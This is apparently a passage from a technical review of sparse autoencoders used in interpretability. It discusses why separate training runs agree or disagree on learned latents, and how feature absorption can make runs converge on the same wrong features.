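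With 160 latents for 80 features, recovery was 0.95 and agreement was 0.77. Song and colleagues explain that several latents can match the same feature about equally well, so different runs may end up with different ones. The scores also differ because recovery averages over only the 80 latents matched to a true feature, whereas agreement averages over all 160. If the latents for the 80 true features matched between runs at 0.95, an average of 0.59 for the other 80 would bring agreement down to 0.77, so low agreement can come mostly from latents that recovery leaves out.

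When the number of latents equalled the number of features, agreement between runs closely followed recovery during training. The TopK autoencoder reached a recovery score of 0.97 and the ReLU autoencoder reached 0.63. This test used 16 features in eight dimensions, where two unrelated dictionaries would score nearly 0.6 by a rough estimate, so the ReLU autoencoder may have recovered very little.

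Runs can also differ because the data do not determine individual features. Gerasimov and colleagues constructed 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 reappeared in almost every run and matched the true features, while latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched poorly. The runs still tended to find similar planes. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane are enough to describe every point in it, so each run could learn different ones. Similarly, unstable latents in GPT-2 occupy much the same part of activation space in every run.

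### When runs agree on a wrong feature

High agreement between runs does not imply that the latents match the true features. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, two runs will learn the same dictionary if a single dictionary minimizes the training loss, training finds it, and some technical conditions hold. None of these conditions requires that dictionary to contain the true features.

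Absorption can make training runs agree on the wrong features. In the earlier example with "snake" and "starts with S", the dictionary with absorption had a lower loss than the true one. Two runs that both learned the dictionary with absorption would agree perfectly, but the "snake" latent in each would have a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the true direction. More training could make the runs more similar without bringing them closer to the true features.

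Indirect evidence suggests that absorption and agreement can increase together. Paulo and Belrose note that absorption tends to worsen with longer training and with fewer active latents, and both changes increased agreement in their experiments. They took this as a sign that absorption was not the main cause of disagreement, but we would also expect this result if different runs absorbed features in the same way. They found no absorption in their own autoencoders, though the measure they used may not suit the part of the network they studied.

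The synthetic experiments on agreement did not include nested features, so they could not test for this problem. *SynthSAEBench* includes nested features, so SAEs could be trained on it with several seeds to compare how much they agree with each other and how well they recover the true features. This would show how often runs converge on the same wrong latents.
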